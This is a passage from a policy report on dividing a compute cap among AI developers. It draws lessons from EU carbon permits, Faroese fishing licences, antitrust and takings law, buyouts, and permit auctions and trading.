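Advance notice lets companies plan, but it also gives them time to act under the old terms. In fishing, a boat owner about to lose a licence has little reason to leave fish in the sea for next year. An AI developer has a similar incentive to train models early, and it keeps those models after its entitlement ends. A gradual schedule does little to prevent this rush. With two years' notice, A has 100 units to use before the change, enough for six of the 16-unit frontier projects. Under the five-step blend, A has 91 units over the same two years, still enough for five.

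A cap that is already in force does much more to prevent a rush, because A can't use more than 50 units a year however close the deadline is. Announcing that a cap will begin in two years is dangerous, because it gives companies a strong reason to buy chips and train as much as possible before then. A regulator should therefore apply the cap at once and give advance notice only of changes in how it divides the permits.

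Notice also gives holders time to lobby. At $1 million a permit, delaying the final division by a year is worth $15 million to A and $5 million to B. D would lose $20 million, but it may still have only two founders and a business plan when legislators debate the delay. A blend creates defenders sooner, since by the third year D has 12 permits and staff who depend on them. It also gives A less reason to fight each step, because A loses $3 million a year at each one instead of $15 million a year all at once. Legislators could also pay A to accept the change.

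### Europe's free emission permits

The EU has found it harder to withdraw free permits from factories than from power companies because of carbon leakage, the movement of production to countries where emissions cost less. Companies now buy about 57% of permits at auction and get the other 43% free, according to *Q&A*, a guide by the climate news site Carbon Brief (Dwyer, 2026). The free permits given out since 2013 have been worth €255 billion.

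Each factory's allocation of free permits depends on a benchmark, the average emissions per unit of output at the 10% of plants that emit least per unit. For steel, cement and some other goods, the EU multiplies this allocation by a factor that shrinks as a charge on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism, is phased in. Importers pay for the emissions from making their goods, so domestic producers should need less protection. The current schedule began in 2026 and ends free permits for these goods in 2034.

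In July 2026, only months after the first cut, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out a slower schedule. A comparison by the steel traders' association in EUROMETAL's *Proposed CBAM factor relaxation maintains import risk* gives both, as the percentage of the free allocation that a factory keeps:

| Year | Schedule in force | Commission's proposal |
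|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| 2027 | 95 | 95 |
| 2028 | 90 | 91.5 |
| 2029 | 77.5 | 81 |
| 2030 | 51.5 | 59 |
| 2031 | 39 | 48 |
| 2032 | 26.5 | 37.5 |
| 2033 | 14 | 27 |
| 2034–2037 | 0 | 15 |
| 2038 | 0 | 0 |

From 2028 to 2037, the proposal gives back 15% of whatever the current schedule takes away:

new factor = old factor + 0.15 × (100 − old factor)

For 2030, that is 51.5 + 0.15 × 48.5, or about 59. Over the whole period, the changes add up to 105.5 percentage points, so each plant would receive slightly more than one extra year of full free allocation. A plant entitled to 100,000 free permits a year before the phase-out would get about 105,500 extra permits in total. At €80 each, close to the price after the proposal, the extra permits would be worth about €8.4 million.

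The extra permits would come with conditions. From 2031, a factory would get 80% of its free allocation once regulators had approved its plan to invest in cutting emissions, and the other 20% once they had verified the results, according to *Out of balance*, a paper from the research institute Öko-Institut (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026). ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets, says companies that moved activities out of the EU would have to return permits. The Commission acknowledges that free permits have not deeply changed industries such as steel, cement and chemicals. This is a good reason to attach conditions, though it hardly supports issuing more free permits.

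The proposal isn't law yet. The Council and the Parliament decide on equal terms, according to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026), and the new factors would apply from 30 September 2027. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, wanted a deal by the end of 2026, while an earlier Council document gave the first quarter of 2027 as the target. Until the Council and the Parliament agree, the legal end date remains 2034.

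*EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (Shah and Meijer, 2026) also reports that negotiators provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 to extend the border charge to another 417 products, made largely of iron, steel or aluminium, from 2028. Under the July proposal, producers of newly added goods who get free permits would keep their full allocation until the next five-year allocation period, then start near the top of the phase-out schedule. Each extension can therefore create a new group of permit holders whose phase-out ends later than everyone else's.

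The phase-out was never complete either. Sectors under the border charge received about 54% of free permits between 2021 and 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*. Graichen and colleagues find no planned end to free permits for the other sectors. In November, negotiators provisionally agreed on about 121 million extra free permits for 2026 to 2030. Industry and several governments had complained that updating two benchmarks cut their allocations too far, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*.

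Ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, had called the carbon market an "existential risk" for important industries. Spain, the Netherlands and five others had asked the Commission not to weaken it. The Commission argues that some risk of leakage remains despite the border charge. Francesco Lombardi Stocchetti of the environmental group Bellona, quoted by Dwyer, replies that the delay risks losing the EU's credibility with investors. Both arguments have merit, but the delay rewards the wrong companies, because a steelmaker that had already invested in cleaner furnaces in the expectation of losing its free permits would have gained more by waiting.

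The shape of the schedule probably made it easier to reopen. By July 2026 factories had lost only 2.5% of their free permits, and the largest single cut, 26 percentage points, was still four years away, so nearly all holders still had most of their permits to defend. The schedule also gave few companies a reason to defend it, because the permits factories lose don't go to new competitors. About 211 million go to the Innovation Fund, which pays for new low-carbon technology, and its future recipients are harder to organise than today's steelmakers.

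An AI regulator could start with a larger cut and give the freed units directly to named entrants. In the example, D would have 4 units after the first step and would lose them if legislators reversed the cut. The regulator might also need something like a border charge. Without one, if domestic companies had to pay for permits while foreign providers served the same customers without them, A would have a reasonable case for keeping its free permits.

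### Fishing rights in the Faroe Islands

The Faroe Islands gave fishing licence holders about ten years' notice. Around the end of 2007, parliament decided to end all licences on 1 January 2018, according to a statement by the Government of the Faroe Islands (2018). *Fisheries policy in the Faroe Islands* counts five systems between 1948 and 2018 for managing the fleet that catches cod and haddock near the islands. The last, which dates from 1996, limited fishing days but not the catch. Both stocks were severely overfished, and the fleet had too many boats to make money. Because this system was in place long before the notice, the overfishing can't simply be the result of owners rushing to beat the deadline.

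The new Faroese fishing licence system was based on the principle that the fish belong to the people of the islands and can never become private property. Companies could no longer sell licences directly to each other and had to use a public auction. The first new licences ran for eight years and went only to Faroese-owned companies that paid their taxes, according to Shetland News' *Faroese nationalise fishing quota* (2018).

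The Faroese government's bill of June 2017 combined several of the methods above. Under its growth rule, quotas up to the 2018 level followed a set allocation, and any increase above that level went to auction (Government of the Faroe Islands, 2017). If a 2018 quota of 100 tonnes later rose to 120, the government would auction the extra 20. Because stocks were overfished, this rule could do little for newcomers until the fish recovered, so the government also wanted to auction 25% of the 2018 quotas. The trade site FiskerForum reported that this made the industry nervous.

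The bill also limited any one company to 17.5% of all fishing rights. A limit like that can change how rights are divided more than the phase-out does. In the example, it would take A from 50 units to 17.5, below the 35 that the regulator planned. Four companies could then hold only 70 of the 100 units, so the limit would work only if at least two more companies could use the rest.

Some quotas went to development projects in places with high unemployment, falling populations or little access to marine resources. In August 2018 the fisheries minister approved nine of 38 applications, for one to four years each, according to the public broadcaster KVF (*Development quotas handed out*, 2018). These quotas let the government support newcomers without giving them permanent rights, although a one-year quota is too short to finance a boat or, in AI, a data centre.

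After the 2019 election, parties that had opposed the auctions formed a new government, and a revised act came into force on 1 January 2020. According to Faroese Seafood's *Fisheries Management in the Faroe Islands*, fishing rights now belong to the owner of a particular vessel. This moved the system back towards people who already had boats, but only partly, since the state still issues the licences and limits their number.

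The old licences ended on the promised date, after ten years' notice. But the new system took effect only two weeks earlier, on 18 December 2017, and its rules were open to argument until almost then. The new allocation lasted two years. For compute, a regulator should write the new division into the same law that ends the old one. A later legislature could still change it, but companies would have had years to invest on the new terms, so more of them would object to a change.

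### Licences that are always for sale

All these schedules require a regulator to decide in advance how much each company should lose. *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2022) proposes a licence that moves to whoever values it most. The holder regularly declares a price, pays a yearly fee equal to a percentage of it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. A high price protects the holder from buyers but costs more in fees. A 20% fee works as if a fifth of the licence expired every year and the holder had to buy it back at its own declared price.

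Suppose a permit is worth $1 million to A. One possible buyer appears each year, and the permit is equally likely to be worth any amount between zero and $2 million to that buyer. If A declares a price p, in millions of dollars, the chance of a sale is 1 − p/2. With a fee rate τ, A's expected result is:

(1 − p/2) × p + (p/2) × 1 − τp

The first term is the money from a possible sale, the second is the value of the permit if A keeps it, and the third is the fee. A's best price is p = 1.5 − τ. Without a fee, A asks for $1.5 million and sells a quarter of the time, even though half of the buyers value the permit more than A does. With a 20% fee, A asks for $1.3 million and sells 35% of the time. With a 50% fee, A asks for $1 million, its true value for the permit, and sells to any buyer who values it more.

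The objection is that such a fee discourages investment, because an improvement raises the price the holder has to declare. Suppose A could improve a licensed network so that it earned $100,000 more every year, and A discounts future income at 10%. If A declares the true value, the improvement is worth this much to it:

value = 100,000 ÷ (0.10 + τ)

Without a fee, the improvement is worth $1 million to A. That value falls to about $667,000 with a 5% fee and $333,000 with a 20% fee. If the improvement cost $500,000, A would make it with the 5% fee but not with the 20% fee.

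Licences with a fixed term discourage investment too. American spectrum licences have traditionally run for 10 or 15 years to encourage companies to build networks, but Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang argue in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* that this makes it difficult to reassign frequencies when more valuable uses appear. When American regulators considered three-year licences, industry groups objected that this was too short to recover the cost of some equipment. Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang agree, but they also say that repeatedly renewing television licences delayed valuable changes at huge cost.

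On the same assumptions, and with no renewal, A's improvement would be worth $614,000 at the start of a ten-year licence and $249,000 at the start of a three-year one. A 5% fee therefore discourages investment less than a ten-year term does, and a 20% fee less than a three-year term. The incentive also stays the same from year to year under a depreciating licence, whereas under a fixed term it shrinks as the end approaches, and in the last year the improvement is worth only $91,000. Weyl and Zhang claim that depreciating licences handle the conflict between investment and reallocation better than existing licences do, but not that they remove it.

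The investment objection is weaker for compute permits than for spectrum. A company that lost a permit would still own its chips and could lease them to the buyer, whereas equipment for one radio band may be of little use in another. But some AI investments are harder to recover. If D bought two of A's permits halfway through an eight-unit training run, A might have to stop the run, so the two would be worth far more to A than their ordinary price. The regulator could let A set one price for all eight permits, or delay the transfer until the run ended.

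Compulsory sale also favours companies with money, so Weyl and Zhang's licence would suit large, established holders better than startups. A could buy all of D's permits at the declared price just to remove a competitor, even if it had no good use for them. D has little revenue and couldn't afford the fee on a price high enough to stop A. Permits from the entrants' reserve should be exempt from both the fee and the duty to sell, at least for the first few years.

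## Legal authority and compensation

Every schedule for moving permits from A to D depends on somebody having the legal power to impose it. A may also demand payment for what it loses.

### Who may impose a division

In the United States, the safest source of that power is an act of Congress. Congress can regulate interstate commerce and can tell an agency to set a cap and divide it, as it did for HFCs. An agency that based such a scheme on an older, more general law would have a weak legal case. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA couldn't shift electricity generation away from coal across the whole grid without clear authorisation from Congress.

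The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The allocation power might cover chips in a crisis, but a president who used it for years to slow civilian research would probably face a lawsuit.

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft bill would narrow this power. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend the model. The bill wouldn't authorize anyone to divide 90 permits among four companies.

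In the EU, the Parliament and the Council would have to pass the law, and the Commission could then run the scheme, as it does for F-gases.

### Why competitors can't divide a cap themselves

Suppose A, B and C agree to cut their total use from 100 units to 90 before any law requires it, with 45 for A, 27 for B and 18 for C. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Some kinds are illegal per se, which means the court doesn't consider justifications. Holland & Knight, a law firm, lists price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions among them. The agreement between A, B and C looks like an output restriction and perhaps a market allocation. The companies could argue that they use compute rather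 than sell it, but a limit on inference also limits how many customers they can serve.

A shared safety motive might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

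Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this law to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until somebody fixes the problem. If each developer decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to pause. A formal agreement carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor fall between these two options, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an agreement.

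Some antitrust lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is lawful as an ancillary restraint, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. An ancillary restraint is a limit that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. This argument seems much stronger for joint testing than for joint allocation. Developers who test models together may need to hold back a release until the tests are done, but testing doesn't require a particular allocation, such as 45 units for A and 27 for B.

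On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies agreed on a slowdown on 12 September, when rival executives endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing. The subscribers also claim that the slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable. Public endorsements are weak evidence of a binding agreement, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove one. But a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damage, and the risk of years in court may deter even lawful cooperation.

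The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition. A, B and C can therefore ask Congress together for a cap of 90, but they can't legally put it into effect themselves while they wait.

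### Existing protection and what a law would change

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face only single damages. The Act excludes agreements to allocate a market, so it would help a joint safety laboratory more than a joint cap. In a 2014 statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department tolerated the sharing of technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement doesn't necessarily cover talks about release dates or the pace of development.

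Until December 2024 the two agencies also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included a safe harbour for groups with up to 20% of the market. They withdrew the guidelines that month and began consulting on new ones in February 2026. ICLE, a research centre, wants them to restore the 20% limit and set a 25% limit for research. The leading AI developers together would probably exceed both limits.

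A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to sue over a particular plan. The letter doesn't bind customers or state attorneys general. Eleven states and the District of Columbia oppose special rules for individual industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

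AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026, senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption at once (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express).

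Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. Guidance without an exemption is reasonable for sharing test results, but it would be too weak for dividing compute, because a private plaintiff could still argue that the division is illegal per se.

A binding law would mostly solve the antitrust problem because, as Felstead notes, a company that obeys a legal duty isn't conspiring with its competitors. Informal approval from officials offers much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that officials had known about and approved their joint buying programme. The voluntary White House Accord would probably not protect companies either.

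Under the Defense Production Act, companies can make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision and use an approved agreement as a defence in an antitrust case. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. The government used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. For a lasting division of compute, however, a regulator should set both the cap and each company's share. The companies could comment publicly, but they shouldn't agree on the numbers among themselves.

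EU law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. It exempts those that bring progress and pass on a fair share of the benefit to consumers, if the restrictions are indispensable and don't eliminate competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. The case shows that an agreement about technical progress can be illegal even if it sets no prices, although the carmakers held back a safer technology and a pacing agreement would hold back a possibly dangerous one.

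### Chips, contracts and permits

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The simplest case is physical seizure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the raisins, even though it could have limited sales without automatically owing anything. A regulator that made A give a tenth of its chips to D would therefore have to pay for them. If the regulator only told A to do a tenth less computing, A would have a much weaker claim to compensation.

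A regulation can still count as a taking if it goes too far. Under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts look at the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners usually lose these cases. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a ban on brickmaking cut the value of a man's land from about $800,000 to $60,000, and the Court awarded him nothing. A company that has to move chips from research to customers would lose far less.

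*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) made an exception for land that loses all economic value. The Court added that owners of movable property should expect that new rules might make it worthless. A temporary pause is unlikely to be a taking in itself. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking.

Contracts for future capacity give their holders even less protection against the government. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's whole output of plate, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but hadn't taken it, so it owed the customer no compensation. If a cap left SpaceX without enough permits to run Colossus 1, Anthropic would have to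 rely on the terms of its lease. Those terms might excuse SpaceX when the law changes, or might leave Anthropic paying for chips it couldn't use. A law should therefore specify whether the owner of a data centre or its tenant needs the permits.

Congress can write a permit so that its holder has almost no claim to compensation when the government withdraws it. The 1990 law that created tradable permits for sulphur dioxide states that a permit "does not constitute a property right" and that the government may limit or end it. Courts give weight to whether a permit can be revoked. In the 1990s a company called American Pelagic spent nearly $40 million on a large fishing vessel and obtained permits, which Congress then cancelled. A trial court awarded the company about $37 million, but an appeals court reversed the award in 2004 because the company, although it still owned the ship, had never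 had a property right to fish in the waters the permits covered.

American Pelagic needed the government's permission to fish from the start, whereas A has been running its chips without a permit. A clause that makes permits revocable therefore protects the government when it later moves permits from A to D, but A could still challenge the original cap under *Penn Central*. Revocable permits are also poor security for a loan, which matters most to D because it has little else to offer a bank.

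### What to pay the companies that lose

Suppose a permit earns its holder $1 million a year and A discounts future income at 10%. Each permanent permit is then worth $10 million, and the 15 permits A has to give up are worth $150 million.

| Method | A receives | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | Nothing | A |
| Two more years of free permits | About $26 million | D, which has to wait |
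| Full buyout | $150 million | Taxpayers, or whoever pays a levy |
| Voluntary exchange | Any price A accepts | D, or a public fund that buys for it |

The value of $150 million depends on permits being scarce. If A received them free, a buyout would pay A for scarcity that the regulator created. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *United States v. Fuller* (1973). The government had taken part of a ranch, and the Court held that it didn't have to pay for the value that the land gained from revocable permits to graze cattle on nearby public land.

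Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, makes a broader case against compensation. He argues that uncertainty about government action resembles other business risks and that markets usually handle it better than government relief does. Suppose A can build a data centre for $100 million that would earn $130 million without a cap and $40 million with one. A thinks there is a 40% chance of a cap. The expected income is 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 40 = $94 million, which is less than the cost, so A doesn't build. If A expects full compensation, it earns $130 million either way and builds. Even compensation for half the loss would raise the expected income to $112 million, enough for A to build. The promise of compensation therefore encourages companies to build data centres that a cap may soon make less useful.

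Free permits during a transition have the same effect on a smaller scale. Kaplow (2003) analyzes compensation, grandfathering and delayed implementation together in one framework because they all change what companies do before a reform. The two extra years in the table amount to a payment of $26 million, regardless of their legal classification.

Adler's *Legal Transitions* restates the argument as depending on two conditions. The new rule must be desirable, and companies must be able to insure against the change unless markets fail. If a compute cap turned out to be a mistake, A would have been right to build. Insurance against a cap would be hard to buy, although shareholders can spread their risk by also owning other companies.

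*Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* argues that guaranteed grandfathering is probably best when the government created an incentive to attract investment. If investors expect the government to break its promise, they will demand a larger incentive from the start. A regulator that wants companies to build secure data centres could therefore promise to honour their entitlements for a fixed number of years. It has less reason to make the same promise to a company that rushed to buy chips after Congress began to debate a cap.

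Shavell (2008) defends grandfathering on different grounds. Replacing equipment costs money, and a company that complied with the old rule already provides part of the benefit. Suppose an old safety rule required monitoring equipment that catches 90% of dangerous jobs, and a new one requires 95%. Companies with the old equipment would pay the full price of replacing it for an improvement of only 5 percentage points, so it may be better to let them keep it until it wears out. This argument supports exempting existing equipment from a technical rule, but it doesn't support letting A keep half of all permits.

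A small cloud provider that borrowed to buy its chips has a fairer claim to compensation than a giant company, whose shareholders can absorb a loss that would bankrupt the small provider. Compensation may also be needed to get the law passed, since A and B together have $200 million worth of permanent permits to defend. Paying a limited sum for losses on old contracts would address much of the fairness concern and cost far less than a full buyout, but it might not be enough to win A's support.

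### The American broadcast incentive auction

The United States used a voluntary exchange to move radio spectrum from television to mobile phones. Congress authorised it in 2012, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the rules in 2014. Microwave Journal's *FCC's Broadcast Incentive Auction Frees 70 MHz for Mobile Broadband* describes two linked auctions, which began in March 2016. In the reverse auction, the FCC offered each participating station a price for giving up its frequencies and lowered that price each round. A station could drop out and stay on air. In the forward auction, mobile companies bid for the spectrum that the stations would release.

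The auction could close only if the mobile companies' bids covered the payments to stations, the cost of moving the remaining stations and the FCC's own costs, and also met a minimum price. When they fell short, the FCC tried again with less spectrum:

| Stage | Television spectrum to clear | Stations' total price | Mobile companies' bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
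| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.05 billion | $19.8 billion |

When the FCC asked for a third less spectrum than in the first stage, the stations' total price fell by 88%. Buying out the last holders to agree can be extremely expensive, so a compute regulator should let the amount it buys depend on the price. A could also hold back some of its permits to raise the price of the rest.

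The payments went to 175 broadcasters, according to Edge Spectrum's *FCC Incentive Auction Reverse Results* (2017), and averaged about $57 million each. Some analysts had forecast proceeds of $30 billion, and the broadcaster E. W. Scripps stayed out of the auction because it thought prices were too low, as Fortune (2017) reported. About $7 billion went to the Treasury, according to Next TV's *FCC*. Mobile companies got 70 of the 84 MHz, and the FCC left the other 14 for wireless microphones and unlicensed devices.

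Stations could choose whether to sell their spectrum rights, but the FCC could require the remaining stations to change channels. It needed to pack them closer together to free one continuous block of spectrum, so 987 stations had to change channels. The notice of 13 April 2017 gave stations 90 days to file construction plans and cost estimates, and scheduled the transition to take 39 months, ending in July 2020. The FCC divided the transition into ten phases because many stations couldn't switch until a neighbouring station had left the channel. A fund of $1.75 billion from the auction paid for the moves, and Congress added $1 billion in 2018.

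The process took eight years from the passage of the law to the end of the move, which would be far too slow for AI. A compute exchange could skip the most time-consuming part, because permits, unlike blocks of spectrum, don't have to be next to each other. An exchange might do less to help startups. The advocacy group Public Knowledge welcomed that competitive carriers and new entrants won most of the spectrum, but the examples it gave were T-Mobile, Comcast and Dish, all large companies. D would need $200 million to buy 20 permanent permits, so the regulator might have to lend it the money or let it pay in instalments.

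### The tobacco quota buyout

When permits can be traded, their current holders may never have received a windfall. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), by the economist Gordon Tullock, explains that the first holders of a valuable privilege keep the gain, while later buyers pay full price and earn only a normal return. Abolishing the privilege then hurts these later buyers.

From the 1930s, US federal quotas limited how much tobacco each farm could sell. By the early 2000s, farmers who needed more quota often rented it for around 50 cents a pound, to grow leaf that sold for less than $2 a pound. When Congress ended the system in 2004, it offered quota owners $7 a pound and active growers $3 a pound, in ten yearly instalments. An owner with 10,000 pounds of quota would get $7,000 a year, compared with about $5,000 in rent. The rent might have continued after the tenth year, but it was far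 from secure, because quotas had fallen by about half since 1997.

The tobacco quota buyout cost about $10 billion. Manufacturers and importers paid for it through a levy based on their market shares, with cigarette makers paying the most. If they passed on the full cost, smokers paid roughly 5 cents more per pack. Manufacturers gained from the reform because leaf became cheaper once farmers no longer had to pay for quota. Between the farm censuses of 2002 and 2007, the number of farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 to 16,000.

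A compute regulator could use a similar levy on all permit holders to buy out old entitlements. If it charged $2 million for each of the 100 permits, it could pay A and B their $200 million in one year. But D, with 20 permits, would owe $40 million of that, so the regulator would need to exempt newcomers or spread the payments over many years.

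## Auctioning and trading permits

A buyout moves permits once, but a company's need for compute can change every few months. If companies are allowed to trade permits, they can adjust to these changes without waiting for the regulator to make a new decision each time.

### From issue to cancellation

Schwartz's *Condensed Version of Marketable Permit Report*, written for a US agency that advises on government procedure, describes the usual steps. A regulator fixes the total number of permits, hands them out or sells them, sets the rules for resale and compares each company's permits with its use. For compute, an electronic registry could do most of the bookkeeping. It would credit company A with 50 numbered permits for the year. If A sold two to company D, both companies would confirm the sale and the registry would move those two permits to D's account. At the end of the year, auditors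 would report each company's use, and the registry would cancel one permit for every unit used.

A company with too few permits pays a penalty. If permits cost $1 million and the penalty is $500,000, breaking the cap is cheaper than obeying it, so the penalty has to be well above the permit price. Schwartz reports that the American market in sulphur dioxide permits achieved nearly 100% compliance with only about 100 staff at the EPA. But the results of a compute audit would be easier to dispute than readings from the meters in power plants' smokestacks.

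A holder can also cancel a permit instead of using it. Environmental groups have bought emission permits to cancel them, and a foundation that wanted slower AI development could do the same with compute permits. Each cancelled permit would lower that year's cap by one unit.

The regulator has to decide whether to allow banking, which means letting companies save permits for later years. Banking would have kept permit prices higher in the trial period of Europe's carbon market. Companies couldn't carry permits from that period into 2008, and with a surplus about to expire, the price fell almost to zero.

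Banking permits is riskier when the cap is meant to slow AI down. If companies saved 20 of their 100 permits each year for four years, they could use 180 units of compute in the fifth, provided they had the chips. Saved permits would also allow more work as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled each year, ten permits saved for two years would cover work that takes 90 units today. The regulator could cancel out this gain by cutting the compute each saved permit allows by two-thirds every year. A simpler rule would let permits expire a few months after the year ends, which would still help a company whose training run slipped from December to January.

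### A trade between two companies

Suppose A's least valuable unit of compute earns it $800,000 a year from low-priority customer requests, and D could earn $1.5 million with the same unit. If D buys the permit for $1 million, A gains $200,000 and D gains $500,000. A different price would divide the gain differently, but the total would still be $700,000.

Now suppose D competes with A, and the extra unit would help D take customers who bring A $1 million a year in profit. A won't sell for less than $1.8 million, which is more than D can pay. The trade fails even though D would make better use of the unit and customers would have received some of A's lost profit through lower prices. Schwartz finds the same problem in existing markets, where established companies have little incentive to sell permits to potential competitors. New airlines have accused large ones of colluding to hoard airport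 slots.

An exchange that matched buyers and sellers anonymously would make it harder for A to refuse to sell to D. With only four companies in the market, though, A could often guess who was buying.

### Uniform-price and combinatorial auctions

In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price per permit. Suppose the regulator sells 20 permits and receives these bids:

| Company | Permits wanted | Bid per permit |
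|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | $1.5 million |
| A | 8 | $1.2 million |
| B | 6 | $1 million |
| C | 5 | $0.8 million |

The regulator starts with the highest bid and works down. D and A get 8 permits each, and B gets the remaining 4. All three pay $1 million per permit, the lowest winning bid, and the regulator collects $20 million.

A large bidder can increase its profit by asking for fewer permits. If A asks for only 5 permits, B gets all 6 it wanted, C gets 1, and the price drops to $0.8 million. A's profit rises from $1.6 million (8 permits at $200,000 each) to $2 million (5 at $400,000), while the public loses $4 million.

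The auction can also leave a bidder with too few permits to use. If B needed all six permits for one training run, the four it won in the original auction would be useless to it. A combinatorial auction avoids this by letting companies bid for whole packages. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) explains why this suits chips. One buyer may need uninterrupted time, while another would accept breaks at a lower price. A third may prefer Nvidia's newer B200 chips but would take more hours on older H100s if they were cheap enough.

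Suppose an operator rents out two sites, North and South, in January and February. Bidder D offers $10 million for North in both months and nothing for either month alone. Bidder A offers either $6 million for North in January or $5 million for South in January. Bidder B offers $3 million for North in February, and bidder C offers $4 million for South in February. The best combination gives North to D in both months, and South to A in January and C in February, for a total of $19 million. Without D, the best total would be $13 million.

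If the operator held a separate auction for each month and site, D might bid $5 million for each month at North. It would lose January to A and win February, which it couldn't use.

The auctioneer can charge each winner the value the other bidders lose because it takes part. D's presence moves A to a site that A values at $1 million less and shuts out B, which bid $3 million, so D pays $4 million. This gives bidders a good reason to state their true values, but D pays much less than its bid, and the public may find that hard to accept. The number of possible packages also grows very quickly with the number of blocks of capacity, from 15 for four blocks to more than a trillion for 40.

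A uniform-price auction is probably enough for permits, because they are interchangeable and the regulator could let a bidder like B set a minimum quantity below which it wants nothing. Combinatorial auctions are more useful for renting out machines, where the location and type of chip matter.

### Harvard's yen and Google's internal market

Institutions have used artificial money to ration computers since the 1960s. *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes an auction for time on Harvard's shared PDP-1. Each user had a budget in an invented currency called yen, with larger budgets for more important projects. Users bid for time in advance, and anyone could take over a booking by bidding more. Users got their yen back once the booked time had passed, so they couldn't accumulate yen, and someone who bid a lot for one session could bid again soon afterwards.

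Prices rose at popular hours, so a student with a small budget could still use the machine when few others wanted it. Sutherland reports that the auction avoided the swings in use that often came with monthly allowances.

Google tried a larger version four decades later. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experimental market in which engineering teams used internal company budgets to bid for long-term quotas. Teams could bid for bundles, such as processors, memory and disk space in one cluster. A simulated clock auction raised the price of each resource in short supply until demand no longer exceeded supply. Google set higher starting prices in its busiest clusters to steer teams towards emptier ones.

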